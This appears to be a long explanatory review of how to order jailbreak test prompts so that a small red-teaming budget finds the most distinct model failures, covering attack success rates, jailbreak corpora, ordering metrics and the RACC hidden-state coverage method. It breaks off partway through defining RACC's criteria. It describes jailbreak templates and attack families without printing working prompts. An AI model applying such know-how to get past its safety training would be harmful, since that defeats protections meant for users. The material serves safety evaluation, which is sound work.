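# Ranking jailbreak test prompts by coverage gain: finding the most distinct failures on a small budget

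## Jailbreak test suites and the cost of running them

Companies train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon. A jailbreak prompt is meant to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. In a form of testing called red-teaming, developers and outside evaluators collect jailbreak prompts, send them to a model and count how often it produces such content. Public collections now hold hundreds of thousands of these prompts, more than most evaluators can afford to run and check, so they have to choose which ones to run first.

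An evaluator with a small budget can pick jailbreak prompts at random, pick texts that differ from one another, or start with the prompts that worked last time. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Peking University, instead ranks prompts by how much each adds to the set of safety-related concepts that earlier prompts have activated inside the model.

### How a jailbreak evaluation runs

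The evaluator sends a prompt to the target model, the model whose safety is in question, and the target model writes a response. A judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether that response counts as a failure. After repeating this for every prompt in the set, the evaluator reports the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = failures ÷ prompts run

Test results depend heavily on the judge's rule for what counts as a failure. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of refusals, counts a response as a failure if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the unsafe request. Under this rule, a response that opens with an apology and then answers anyway is a failure, but one that opens with "Sure" and gives nothing useful is not.

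An ASR therefore describes a whole set-up, not just a model. In *SoK*, a review of 272 studies, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) list what it depends on: the target model, the attack, any defense around the model, the sample of prompts and the judge. When they rejudged identical responses, the measured rate changed with the description of the harmful behavior they gave the judge. They also found that a model can have a low ASR because it failed to carry out a convoluted request, not because it is safe. Chance also affects the rate. Xie and colleagues mostly ran their models with some randomness switched on, and under that setting a prompt that fails once may pass on the next try.

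ASR also does not measure the variety of failures. Five hundred rewordings of one successful prompt can give an ASR close to 100% and still expose only one weakness.

### What the large corpora contain

JailbreakDB, the largest collection discussed here, has 445,752 jailbreak prompts and 1,094,122 benign ones. Hong and colleagues assembled it from 48 sources. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents JailBreakV-28K, a set of 28,000 test cases for models that accept images as well as text. Size is a poor guide to variety in both collections, as the construction of JailBreakV-28K shows.

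Luo and colleagues started with 2,000 harmful requests spread over 16 safety policies. They applied existing attack methods to these requests, including 78 templates that many requests share, and got 89,940 prompts. They tested these on eight models and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most. The benchmark pairs each of those texts with four images (a blank image, random noise, a natural photograph and a generated picture), which makes 20,000 cases. Its other 8,000 cases put the attack in the image. The text prompts worked regardless of the image beside them. For testing a text-only model, the 20,000 text-attack cases contain only 5,000 different texts, based on at most 2,000 different requests.

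Older and smaller datasets also contain near-duplicate prompts, and newer ones often borrow from them. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared each of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, with all the others. More than 45% were near-identical to another prompt at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, against nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench, another standard set, had less duplication, with 16% of its prompts counted as duplicates at 0.85, against 3.5% for the matching mathematics sample. No similarity threshold is standard, so the comparison with GSM8K is more informative than the raw percentages.

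Near-duplicate prompts seem to add little on average for the cost of running them, but some do behave differently. When Xie and colleagues rephrased their instructions as questions, six of eight models complied slightly less often, in one case by 13 percentage points. Golchin and Wetter therefore probably go too far in inferring that one response is enough to test the model on the intent that a group of near-duplicates shares.

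Prompts written by language models add further repetition. Luo and colleagues had to screen each new batch of generated requests for similarity to the ones they already had, and stopped when further rounds added almost nothing. The datasets they merged also contained requests that were harmless or made little sense, which they revised by hand. Many well-formed jailbreak prompts also fail against a given model. Wei and colleagues reproduce these problems in their experiments. Rewordings and benign prompts make up half of the pool in one experiment, and failed attempts make up 70% in another. The researchers chose these shares, and a real corpus may contain fewer or more such prompts.

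Topic coverage is also uneven. Xie and colleagues sorted ten earlier datasets into a single list of harm categories and found more than three times as many tests for fraud as for self-harm. A random sample from such a pool will be similarly unbalanced.

### The datasets used in the ranking experiments

SORRY-Bench was a response to that imbalance. It has 440 prompts, ten in each of 44 harm categories, and a further 8,800 that reword the originals in 20 ways. Its equal category sizes make it convenient for checking whether a ranking reaches many categories early. It also separates models well. Across 56 models, the share of unsafe requests fulfilled ranged from under 10% to more than half.

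*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) mainly tests for the opposite of a jailbreak, a model refusing a safe prompt. It has 80,000 safe prompts that models tend to refuse, in ten categories such as violence, privacy and hate. It also has a set of toxic prompts, so that a model cannot score well by accepting everything. The toxic set is the relevant one for jailbreak testing, and it is partly a by-product of making the safe one. Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite each one into prompts meant to be harmless. A panel of three models checked the results, and the prompts that did not pass went into the toxic set.

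Cui and colleagues, who made the test set, say it has 600 prompts, while Wei and colleagues describe "thousands". The makers' figure is safer to use. Some of the prompts are also mild. For example, one that Wei and colleagues take from their OR-Bench test suite asks how the model would protect user data from hackers.

Wei and colleagues mix benign prompts into their pools as invalid tests, which a good ranking should leave until last. These prompts come from the 52,000 examples of everyday instructions and answers used at Stanford to train *Alpaca*, an instruction-following model (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023).

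### What one test costs

A model processes a prompt faster than it generates a response. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them all through its layers together in a single forward pass. It then generates the response one token at a time, with another pass for each, so a response of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 consecutive passes. Xie and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens.

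*Budgeted Attack Scheduling* gives a sense of the totals on current models.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tried up to five attacks per harmful request and stopped at the first success. When attacks were ordered by past success, a request used an average of 1,366 tokens against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3,535 against GPT-5.2 and 7,979 against Gemma-4-26B. Adding a safety filter to GPT-5.2 raised that model's average to 13,321 because more attacks failed, so more were tried per request.

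Then someone has to judge the response. Xie and colleagues measured how well automatic judges agree with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (100 is perfect). The times are for one pass over the benchmark.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 78.9 | about 260 seconds |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 74.9 | about 1,200 seconds |
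| Mistral-7b, fine-tuned on human labels | 81.0 | about 11 seconds |
| Keyword matching | 37.3 | close to zero |

A judging pass with GPT-4o could cost $3 and take 20 minutes. At that rate, judging one response for every jailbreak prompt in JailbreakDB would cost roughly $3,000 and take two weeks of continuous running. The small fine-tuned judge would need about three hours, and a person spending one minute on each response would need nearly four working years.

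For a single small model with a cheap automatic judge, running the whole suite may be feasible, and ranking the prompts helps little. Budget becomes a constraint when people judge the outputs, when the target model is only available through a paid service, or when the suite has to be rerun for every new version and defense. Hong and colleagues started with 100 harmful requests and recorded 166,200 outputs across combinations of models, attacks and defenses.

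### Hidden states and access to the model

While it reads a prompt, a model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer updates that vector. The vector at a given layer is a hidden state. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, write the update inside one block of the model as two steps:

h′ = h + attention(h)

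next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

In each block, the attention step brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the MLP, a small neural network, then transforms the result. Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the models in the RACC experiments, has 32 of these blocks. Before the model writes a response, its hidden states contain information about what the prompt asks for, so a ranking based on them needs only the reading pass, not a response or a judge.

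In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, hidden states for 8,000 queries took up 5.2 terabytes, or about 650 megabytes per query. Practical methods therefore store only a small part of this data.

To read a model's hidden states, an evaluator needs white-box access, which covers the model's internals, including its parameters. Black-box access shows only inputs and outputs, and gray-box access adds limited signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to its words. Anyone can have white-box access to a model with downloadable weights, and a developer has it to its own models, but an outside evaluator using a closed commercial service normally does not. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method is therefore untested on closed services, and that it is also untested on models larger than the 7 to 13 billion parameters they tried.

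### The ordering problem

Suppose an evaluator has a candidate pool of N prompts and a budget of B, the number of prompts they can afford to run and judge, with B much smaller than N. For each prompt p, let y(p) be 1 if the target model's response is a failure and 0 if it is not. Let k(p) be the kind of failure, under some stated rule for telling kinds apart. The task is to put the pool in an order that makes this number as large as possible:

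D(B) = the number of different values of k(p) among the first B prompts with y(p) = 1

If the evaluator knew y and k beforehand, they could simply put one prompt from each kind of failure first. But learning y and k requires running the tests, which the ranking is meant to avoid. The ranking therefore has to use information available earlier, such as the text of the prompts, their hidden states or results from other models.

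Maximizing D(B) differs from maximizing ASR, which counts each repeat of a success as much as the first. It also differs from the objective in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, which is to get at least one success on each harmful request within a fixed number of attempts.

Ordering is easy to confuse with filtering and selecting. Filtering removes items that do not belong in the pool, such as benign prompts and duplicates, and may leave far more than B prompts. Selecting picks a set of B prompts and ignores their sequence. Ordering ranks the whole pool, so an evaluator with an uncertain budget can stop at any point and still have run a sensible selection. This distinction affects how to read the RACC results, because the experiment that Wei and colleagues call test suite prioritization is closer to filtering. It measures how early valid prompts appear in a pool full of rewordings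 and benign items, so a method could do well on it and still put the valid prompts in a poor order.

None of these tasks involves writing new attacks, which is a separate line of research and changes the pool of prompts. Reordering the pool can reveal a failure sooner, but only if at least one prompt in the pool triggers it.

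## What counts as a distinct failure and how an ordering is scored

A failure is distinct if its kind has not yet appeared in the ordering. The evaluator states the rule k(p), which sorts failures into kinds, before running the tests. D(B) counts the kinds of failure among the first B prompts, so it depends on this rule. D(B) is the total number of failures if the rule makes each one its own kind, but stays at 1 after the first failure if the rule puts them all into one kind.

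### Four rules for telling failures apart

The simplest rule is to count failures by harm category, so two failures are the same if they produce the same type of harmful content, such as fraud advice or hate speech. Wei and colleagues use this rule in the RACC experiments. It takes almost no work to apply, because benchmark prompts usually come with a category label. But the count can't exceed the number of categories, which is 44 for SORRY-Bench and 10 for the toxic set of OR-Bench, and some categories are very broad. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) takes its 14 categories from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. One of them, non-violent crimes, includes labor trafficking, money laundering, theft, drug offenses and hacking.

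Another rule groups failures by attack family, the technique that got past the model's training, such as role play or slang. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, automates the labeling with a sentence encoder, which turns each successful attack and seven short descriptions of techniques into vectors. Each attack gets the label of the nearest description, or "Other" if none is close. A prompt that combines two techniques therefore gets only one label, and "Other" may hold attacks that have nothing in common.

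Evaluators can also use the two rules together. Wang and colleagues build a grid of risk categories and attack styles and treat each cell as a separate behavior, because an attack style can work in many risk categories and many styles can work in the same category.

A semantic cluster is a group of texts whose vectors lie close together. Clustering needs no list of categories, but the evaluator has to choose what to compare (prompts, responses or both), which encoder to use and how close texts must be to share a cluster. Clusters can show repetition that harm categories miss. In three runs, Tava trained one model to attack another and tested the attacker on the same 26 harmful requests. By the end, its success rate on a first attempt had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points, but the average distance between its attacks on the same request had fallen to 61–63% of its starting value. A count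 of harm categories could not have shown this narrowing, because the requests never changed.

The shared-cause rule treats two failures as the same if one fix removes both. It comes from ordinary software testing, where the fix is a code change. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) examines fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and record which ones crash it. AFL, a popular fuzzer, classifies a crash as new based on which parts of the code the input ran. One program had 57,142 unique crashes by this measure. When the researchers applied the program's later patches, nine patches fixed all the crashes.

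Grouping crashes by the chain of functions running at the time came closer to the truth, but it still split a single bug into about 46 groups on average. It also mixed different bugs together, as about 16% of the groups for one bug contained crashes from another. Grouping by similarity can therefore both overcount and undercount causes.

Neural networks have no faulty line of code to patch, so researchers testing image classifiers use clusters of failures as a stand-in for causes. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) clusters misclassified images by their features and assumes that different clusters have different causes, which it describes as an approximation. *CAFD* (2026) adopts the method because two test sets with the same number of failures can expose very different numbers of faults.

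A single fix often affects many jailbreak failures. In *Rapid Response* (2024), a filter fine-tuned on a few examples of known jailbreaks also blocked many attacks of other kinds. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) describes a correction to the hidden states of a model that reads images and text. The correction was derived from 50 successful and 50 refused prompts in one harm category, and it substantially reduced ASR in four others. Failures in all five categories may therefore share a cause, although some failures remained after the correction.

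Shared cause is the most useful rule for a developer because it counts the repairs needed. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to build and test the fixes first. The evaluator also has to limit the fixes' side effects, since a fix that made the model refuse everything would remove every jailbreak failure. The groups can overlap as well, because one fix may remove failures A and B while another removes B and C. For ranking experiments, the best practical choice is probably to count each pair of harm category and attack family as one distinct failure, then check a sample of the failures for shared causes.

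### Two hard cases

A template is fixed wording that can go around many requests. Suppose one template succeeds with twenty requests from five harm categories. Separately, suppose one request succeeds through two unrelated templates.

| Rule | One template, twenty requests | One request, two templates |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | 5 | 1 |
| Attack family | 1 | 2 |
| Cluster by wording of the prompt | probably 1 or a few | probably 2 |
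| Cluster by topic | up to 20 | 1 |
| Shared cause | 1, if blocking the template stops them all | 1 or 2, depending on the fix |

In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured almost exactly these cases on prompts from JailBreakV-28K. They scored a set's diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between each item and its nearest neighbors, using several encoders. The figures below are averages over three sets of each type.

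| Encoder | One template, many topics | Many templates, one topic |
|---|---|---|
| General sentence encoder | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA-Guard, a safety classifier | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| DuoGuard, another safety classifier | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The single-topic sets score as more varied than the others with the sentence encoder, much less varied with LLaMA-Guard, and almost equally varied with DuoGuard. "Semantic cluster" therefore defines a single rule only when the evaluator names the encoder.

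Published counts also depend on the rule for what counts as distinct. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents, the first 500 successful attacks covered 9 risk categories and 12 attack strategies. They covered more than 95 combinations of the two in one test setting and more than 65 in the other. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the RACC team) reports 47 vulnerabilities in an open model. These covered six threat categories and included 12 new attack patterns, so the result could accurately be reported as 47, 12 or 6, depending on what is counted.

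### Scores at a fixed budget

The most direct scores for an ordering are the number of failures among its first B prompts and the number of distinct failures among them, D(B). If failures count as distinct when they fall in different harm categories, D(B) is the number of categories in which the evaluator has found a failure.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* uses Success@K, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the first K attacks works. It also reports average total attempts, the average number of attacks needed per request, counted as K when none works. Like ASR, Success@K does not measure the variety of failures, since a single template that works on nearly every request can produce a high score.

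The chance level for Success@K is the score expected from a random order. If s of the N attacks in a library work on a request, trying them in random order finds one that works within K attempts with probability 1 − C(N−s, K)/C(N, K), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 30 attacks, three of which work, the probability at K = 5 is 43%.

### The cumulative curve and its area

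A score at one budget doesn't show how an ordering performs at other budgets. To compare whole orderings, evaluators draw a cumulative curve that plots the share of all valid prompts reached against the share of the pool tested. Valid prompts are the ones evaluators want to reach early, and the definition varies by experiment. In one RACC experiment, they are prompts that are neither benign nor rewordings, and in another they are successful attacks. The area under the curve (AUC) is high when valid prompts come early.

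Let v be the share of the pool that is valid. If the curve ends at 1, three reference values follow from its shape:

- A random order reaches valid prompts at a steady average rate, so the curve follows the diagonal and the area is about 0.5.
- A perfect order climbs in a straight line to 1 by the time it has used a share v of the pool, and then stays flat. The area is a triangle of v/2 plus a rectangle of 1 − v, which makes 1 − v/2.
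- The worst order stays at zero until only valid prompts remain, which leaves a triangle of v/2.

AUC can therefore only range from 0.25 to 0.75 when half the pool is valid, and from 0.15 to 0.85 when 30% is valid. The two RACC experiments have these proportions, so their AUCs are not on the same scale. The range is narrower still if an experiment ranks batches that mix valid and invalid prompts, because reordering batches cannot separate the prompts within them.

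A simple rescaling makes such results comparable:

rescaled score = (AUC − v/2) ÷ (1 − v)

This conversion gives 0 for the worst order, 0.5 on average for a random order and 1 for a perfect order. The result is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen valid prompt comes before a randomly chosen invalid one. Researchers who rank chemical compounds for drug discovery use the same conversion, as in *A desirability-based multi objective approach for the virtual screening discovery*. A score of 0.65 before conversion becomes 0.80 when half the pool is valid, but 0.71 when 30% is.

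*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) instead divides the area under a curve of fault types by the best possible area. If this method is applied to valid prompts, a perfect order scores 1, but a random order no longer scores 0.5. If half the pool is valid, a random order would score 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

The RACC experiments also report the valid ratio at 50% of batches. This could mean the share of selected prompts that are valid, or the share of all valid prompts already selected. If half the pool is valid, the two are equal, and a random order scores 0.5 on average while a perfect order scores 1. If 30% of the pool is valid, a random order would average 0.3 on the first reading and 0.5 on the second.

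### APFD

Software testers have long had a score for how early an ordering finds different faults. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) describes the average percentage of faults detected (APFD) as the most used metric for ordering tests:

APFD = 1 − (TF1 + TF2 + … + TFm)/(nm) + 1/(2n)

Here n is the number of tests in the ordering and m is the number of faults they can reveal. TF1 is the position of the first test that reveals fault 1, and so on for the other faults. The last term is a small correction that counts each fault as found halfway through its test. For jailbreaks, the tests are prompts and the faults are distinct failures. If five prompts can reveal two distinct failures, and these first appear at positions 1 and 4, APFD is 1 − 5/10 + 1/10 = 0.6.

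APFD is the area under a cumulative curve of distinct failures. If every valid prompt counts as its own fault, APFD is the AUC described above, with a chance level of 0.5. If several prompts reveal the same fault, chance is higher, because any one of them is enough to find it. Suppose f prompts reveal a fault. In a random order, they split the remaining prompts into f + 1 stretches of equal average length, so the first of them appears on average at position (n + 1)/(f + 1). That fault then contributes about f/(f + 1) to the chance score, which is 0.5 for one prompt, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for nine.

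In the experiments on ordinary software in *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019), random orderings scored from 0.52 to 0.89 on APFD, depending on how the researchers had chosen the configurations to test. Where random orderings scored 0.89, the researchers' method scored 0.97. The category-coverage curves in the RACC experiments call for the same caution, because chance is above 0.5 if categories have more than one batch each.

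APFD also assumes that the evaluator will run every test. *Test Case Selection and Prioritization Using Machine Learning* (2021), a literature review, describes a normalized version, NAPFD, for budgets that run out first. *Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Test Case Prioritization and Selection in Continuous Integration* (2018) writes it as:

NAPFD = p − (average position of the failures found)/n + p/(2n)

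Here n is the number of tests actually run and p is the share of detectable failures found. When this version is used to count distinct failures, finding another kind can lower the score. Suppose a pool has ten kinds of failure and the budget is 50. Finding one kind at position 1 scores 0.08, but finding a second kind at position 50 lowers the score to −0.31 because the average position becomes much later. Dividing the sum of positions by all ten kinds, found or not, fixes this. On a small fixed budget, D(B) is easier to interpret.

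APFD also assumes that every test costs the same. *How Do Static and Dynamic Test Case Prioritization Techniques Perform* (2018) describes a variant, APFDc, that weights tests by cost and faults by severity. This would suit jailbreak testing, where a test's cost varies with response length and some failures are far more dangerous than others.

### How many distinct failures a random sample finds

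Suppose n_k prompts in a pool of N produce failures of kind k. There are C(N, B) ways to choose B prompts, and C(N − n_k, B) of them contain no prompt of that kind. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability of missing the kind altogether, a step that *The mean and variance of phylogenetic diversity under rarefaction* (2012) sets out for biological samples. Subtracting from 1 and adding up over all kinds gives the average for a random sample:

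expected D(B) = sum over k of [1 − C(N − n_k, B)/C(N, B)]

Ecologists use this formula to compare the number of species at sites where they collected samples of different sizes. *Application of Phytosociological Information in the Evaluation of the Management* credits it to Hurlbert (1971).

Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts, the budget is 50, and 168 of the prompts each produce one of ten kinds of failure. One kind comes from 80 prompts, another from 40, a third from 20, and the other seven from 4 each.

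| Prompts of this kind | Number of such kinds | Chance of finding each | Expected kinds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 98.6% | 0.99 |
| 40 | 1 | 87.7% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 1 | 64.5% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 7 | 18.6% | 1.30 |

Random sampling finds about 3.8 kinds on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, so comparing a ranking with a single random draw could easily mislead. A perfect order finds all ten kinds in its first ten prompts. Nearly all of the gap between random sampling and a perfect order comes from the rare kinds. A random sample would need about 440 prompts to have a 90% chance of finding a given rare kind.

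An ordering can also do worse than random. If its first 50 prompts all trigger the most common kind of failure, its ASR is 100% but it finds only that one kind. The random sample averages about eight failures, an ASR of 16.8%, but finds nearly four times as many kinds.

APFD captures little of this difference. Over the whole pool, a random order scores about 0.85 and a perfect one 0.995. In a random order, each rare kind first appears at position 200 on average, which is early in a list of 1,000 but far beyond a budget of 50.

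Random sampling does better when the kinds of failure are equally common. If the same 168 failing prompts are split evenly, with 16 or 17 of each kind, a random sample of 50 finds about 5.8 kinds instead of 3.8, which narrows the gap to a perfect order from 6.2 kinds to 4.2. More frequent failures narrow it further. Random sampling finds 8.8 kinds when there are 40 failing prompts of each kind, and 9.9 when there are 80. A ranking method therefore helps most when some kinds of failure are rare, and adds almost nothing when all of them are common.

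The rule for telling failures apart also affects this gap. Suppose a coarser rule merges the seven rare kinds into one kind with 28 prompts. Random sampling from the same pool now finds 3.3 of four kinds, or 82%, up from 38% under the finer rule. An evaluator using the coarser rule might reasonably decide that ranking is not worth the trouble, even though a random sample misses most of the kinds that the finer rule distinguishes.

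## Measuring coverage: from neurons to safety concepts

To rank a prompt before running it, an evaluator has to estimate what it would add to the prompts already chosen. RACC makes this estimate with a coverage criterion, a rule that scores how much of a defined set of items a test suite has exercised:

coverage = items that at least one test exercises ÷ all items in the set

The items a coverage criterion counts can be lines of code, neurons or, in RACC, safety concepts. The choice matters because any new item raises coverage, even if it has nothing to do with safety.

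### From code to neurons

Coverage comes from ordinary software testing. Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that the tests execute, and branch coverage measures whether the tests take every path out of each decision. Suppose a ticket program charges half price to customers under 18 and full price to everyone else. If every test uses an adult, the half-price instruction never runs. The coverage score reveals this gap even if nobody knows whether the instruction contains an error. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space standard that requires 100% statement coverage for software at two levels of criticality.

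Statement coverage is not useful for a neural network because the network runs the same code on every input, so a single test covers all of it. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which counts a neuron (a unit that outputs one number) as covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test. *DeepXplore* searched for inputs that raised neuron coverage and made similar models disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 models, including cases where a self-driving car would hit a guard rail.

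Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to code coverage. A programmer writes each instruction for a purpose, but training does not give each neuron a separate role, and one behavior can involve many neurons. A tester therefore learns less from covering a neuron than from covering an instruction.

Ma and colleagues made the idea finer-grained with k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC). They take the range between a neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divide it into k equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

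KMNC = sections reached ÷ (k × number of neurons)

If a neuron's range is 0 to 5 and k is 10, two tests with outputs of 1.2 and 4.7 cover two of its ten sections. KMNC can register a neuron that the tests have activated only weakly, which a single threshold cannot do. But it requires running the model on its training data first.

### Five criteria that work on language models

That requirement rules out KMNC for large language models, and Zhou and colleagues rejected it along with two other criteria that need the same ranges. They also rejected a family of criteria that compare each test's neuron outputs with those from the training data. They estimated that their 8,000 stored queries were 0.0002% of the training data, so storing hidden states for all of it at the same rate would take about 2.6 million terabytes. Other criteria trace cause and effect between neurons or follow paths through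 the network. Researchers designed these for small networks, and one takes hundreds of times as long to run as neuron coverage.

Five criteria remained. They treat each number in the output of an attention or MLP step as a neuron:

- Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one prompt.
- Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that rank among the k highest outputs in their layer for at least one prompt.
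- Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) is the number of different combinations of top-k neurons across the layers.
- TensorFuzz coverage (TFC) is a number of clusters. It treats a layer's outputs as one vector, and a prompt starts a new cluster if its vector is farther than a set distance from the others, as *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains.
- NeuraL Coverage (NLC) measures how widely the outputs in a layer vary and how much they vary together. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, write it as the sum of the absolute covariances between neurons in a layer, added up over all layers.

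NC and TKNC run from 0 to 1. The other three have no fixed maximum, so researchers usually report the percentage by which coverage grows when they add prompts to a suite.

The thresholds depend heavily on the model. Zhou and colleagues set the NC threshold at 0.1 for one model and 50 for another because their typical outputs differ so much in size. An NC of 0.5 on one model therefore can't be compared directly with 0.5 on another.

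All five criteria can work from the reading pass alone. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes versions that also count neurons active at any point during the response, but these require the model to generate that response.

### What 500 extra prompts add

Zhou and colleagues tested the five criteria on four open models (OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it). They started with a suite of 1,500 everyday queries and added 500 prompts of a single type: paraphrases of queries in the suite, harmful requests with no attack attached, or attack prompts from JailBreakV-28K. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them by hand. Under a good criterion, coverage should grow little with the paraphrases and a lot with the attack prompts.

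The table shows the growth in coverage in the attention layers, averaged over the four models.

| Criterion | 500 paraphrases | 500 plain harmful requests | 500 attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 3.16% | 6.23% | 15.23% |
| TKNC | 7.50% | 11.31% | 17.37% |
| TKNP | 33.02% | 24.58% | 32.99% |
| TFC | 24.09% | 23.33% | 45.88% |
| NLC | 2.77% | 1.68% | 44.03% |

NC and TKNC can detect some repetition. Adding attacks raised NC almost five times as much as adding paraphrases did, and TKNC more than twice as much. When the researchers replaced 500 of the original queries with paraphrases, keeping the suite at 1,500 prompts, NC fell by 4.04% and TKNC by 5.60%.

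TKNP cannot distinguish attacks from paraphrases. It grew by a third for each, in line with adding 500 prompts to the original 1,500. On Llama-2, the original 1,500 queries had already produced 1,500 different patterns, even though the researchers recorded only the top neuron in each layer. So many combinations are possible across the layers that nearly every new text produces its own. The plain harmful requests produced only about 370 new patterns, almost the same number on all four models, probably because some of the 500 were exact repeats. TKNP therefore seems to count distinct texts, which an evaluator could do without examining the model's internals.

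TFC and NLC growth varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. For attacks, NLC grew by 109% on OPT-125M but only 5% on Llama-2. TFC on Llama-2 grew by about 25% for both paraphrases and attacks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that NC and TKNC are the most dependable of the five.

However, these results do not show that NC detects safety failures. The base suite contained only ordinary questions, while many attack prompts use templates and elaborate instructions, so NC could be responding to the unusual text. The results for Pythia-12B suggest this, because it had no safety training to bypass, yet attacks raised its NC by 24%, more than the 19% for the safety-trained Llama-2.

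Ren and colleagues found something similar on older and mostly smaller language models. Inputs designed to make a model fail raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with added noise, so most of the gain came from novelty. The criteria were better at measuring variety, tracking the number of categories in a suite in 30 of 33 configurations. Neuron coverage can probably help an evaluator avoid a repetitive suite, but it is little help in predicting which prompts will succeed.

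Ranking jailbreak prompts is also harder than the task in this experiment. Nearly every candidate prompt is already an attack, so telling attacks apart from everyday questions doesn't help much.

On Llama-2, NC separated attacks from paraphrases best in the middle of the model, in blocks 5 to 21 of 32. Zhou and colleagues also measured coverage after each of the first ten tokens the models generated. In the three larger models, the difference between attacks and paraphrases shrank as the response went on, so the last token of the prompt was the best place to measure.

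### Extracting safety concepts

RACC counts directions in hidden-state space instead of individual neurons. A direction can combine thousands of numbers, so it can represent a pattern that no single neuron captures. Wei and colleagues extract the directions in five steps:

1. Choose a calibration set, by default 100 harmful prompts. They take it from the same benchmark as the prompts they will test and give priority to prompts that have already jailbroken the target model.
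2. Run each prompt through the model and keep its hidden state h(x) at layers 15 to 18, out of 32.
3. At each layer, compute the average hidden state of the calibration set, μ0, and subtract it from every hidden state. This is called centring.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the centred hidden states. PCA finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. RACC keeps the first 64 directions, v_1 to v_64, and treats each one as a safety concept.
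5. For any new prompt x, compute how far its hidden state lies from the average along each direction:

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ0)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with μ0 = (1, 2), h(x) = (6, 7) and v_j = (0.6, 0.8). The difference from the average is (5, 5), and the activation is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. The calculation is the same for Llama-2-7b-chat, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries.

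RACC computes coverage separately for each of the four layers and averages the scores. It therefore needs only 256 numbers per prompt, or about one kilobyte, instead of the full hidden states. The ranges and thresholds come from the calibration set, so it needs no training data.

Building the calibration set also requires testing. At an ASR of 10%, an evaluator who wants 100 successful jailbreaks must run and judge about 1,000 prompts, which could be many times the budget for the ranked prompts. The evaluator needs fewer new tests if earlier tests of the same model already supply the successes, or if the set can include harmful prompts that failed.

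The number of prompts also limits the number of concepts. After centring, 100 prompts can define at most 99 directions, and RACC keeps 64 of them. The later directions describe small differences between a few prompts, so another sample of 100 could produce quite different ones.

PCA produces unlabeled directions, so Wei and colleagues interpret some of them by reading the prompts with the highest activations, and give them names such as weapons and self-harm. A direction with no clear meaning still counts as one of the 64 concepts.

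### Three criteria for single concepts

Wei and colleagues define six criteria on these activations, three of which apply to one concept at a time. In the formulas, S is the test suite.

SFC counts the concepts that at least one prompt activates strongly:

SFC = number of concepts j with f_j(x) > ε for some x in S ÷ 64

SFC is neuron coverage with concepts in place of neurons. The default threshold ε is 5.0. A prompt raises SFC most when it strongly activates several new concepts at once.

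TKFC counts the concepts that rank among a prompt's k highest:

TKFC = number of concepts in the top k for some x in S ÷ 64

The default k is 2, so a prompt can add at most two concepts at each layer, even if it activates more. Setting k to 1 would not work on Vicuna, another model in the RACC experiments. TKFC was then 1/64 for every suite in the published comparison, which means at each layer the same concept ranked first for every prompt.

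FIC also records how strong an activation is. It divides the range of each concept's activations on the calibration set into K bins, by default 10, and counts the combinations of concept and bin that the prompts reach:

FIC = number of combinations reached ÷ (64 × K)

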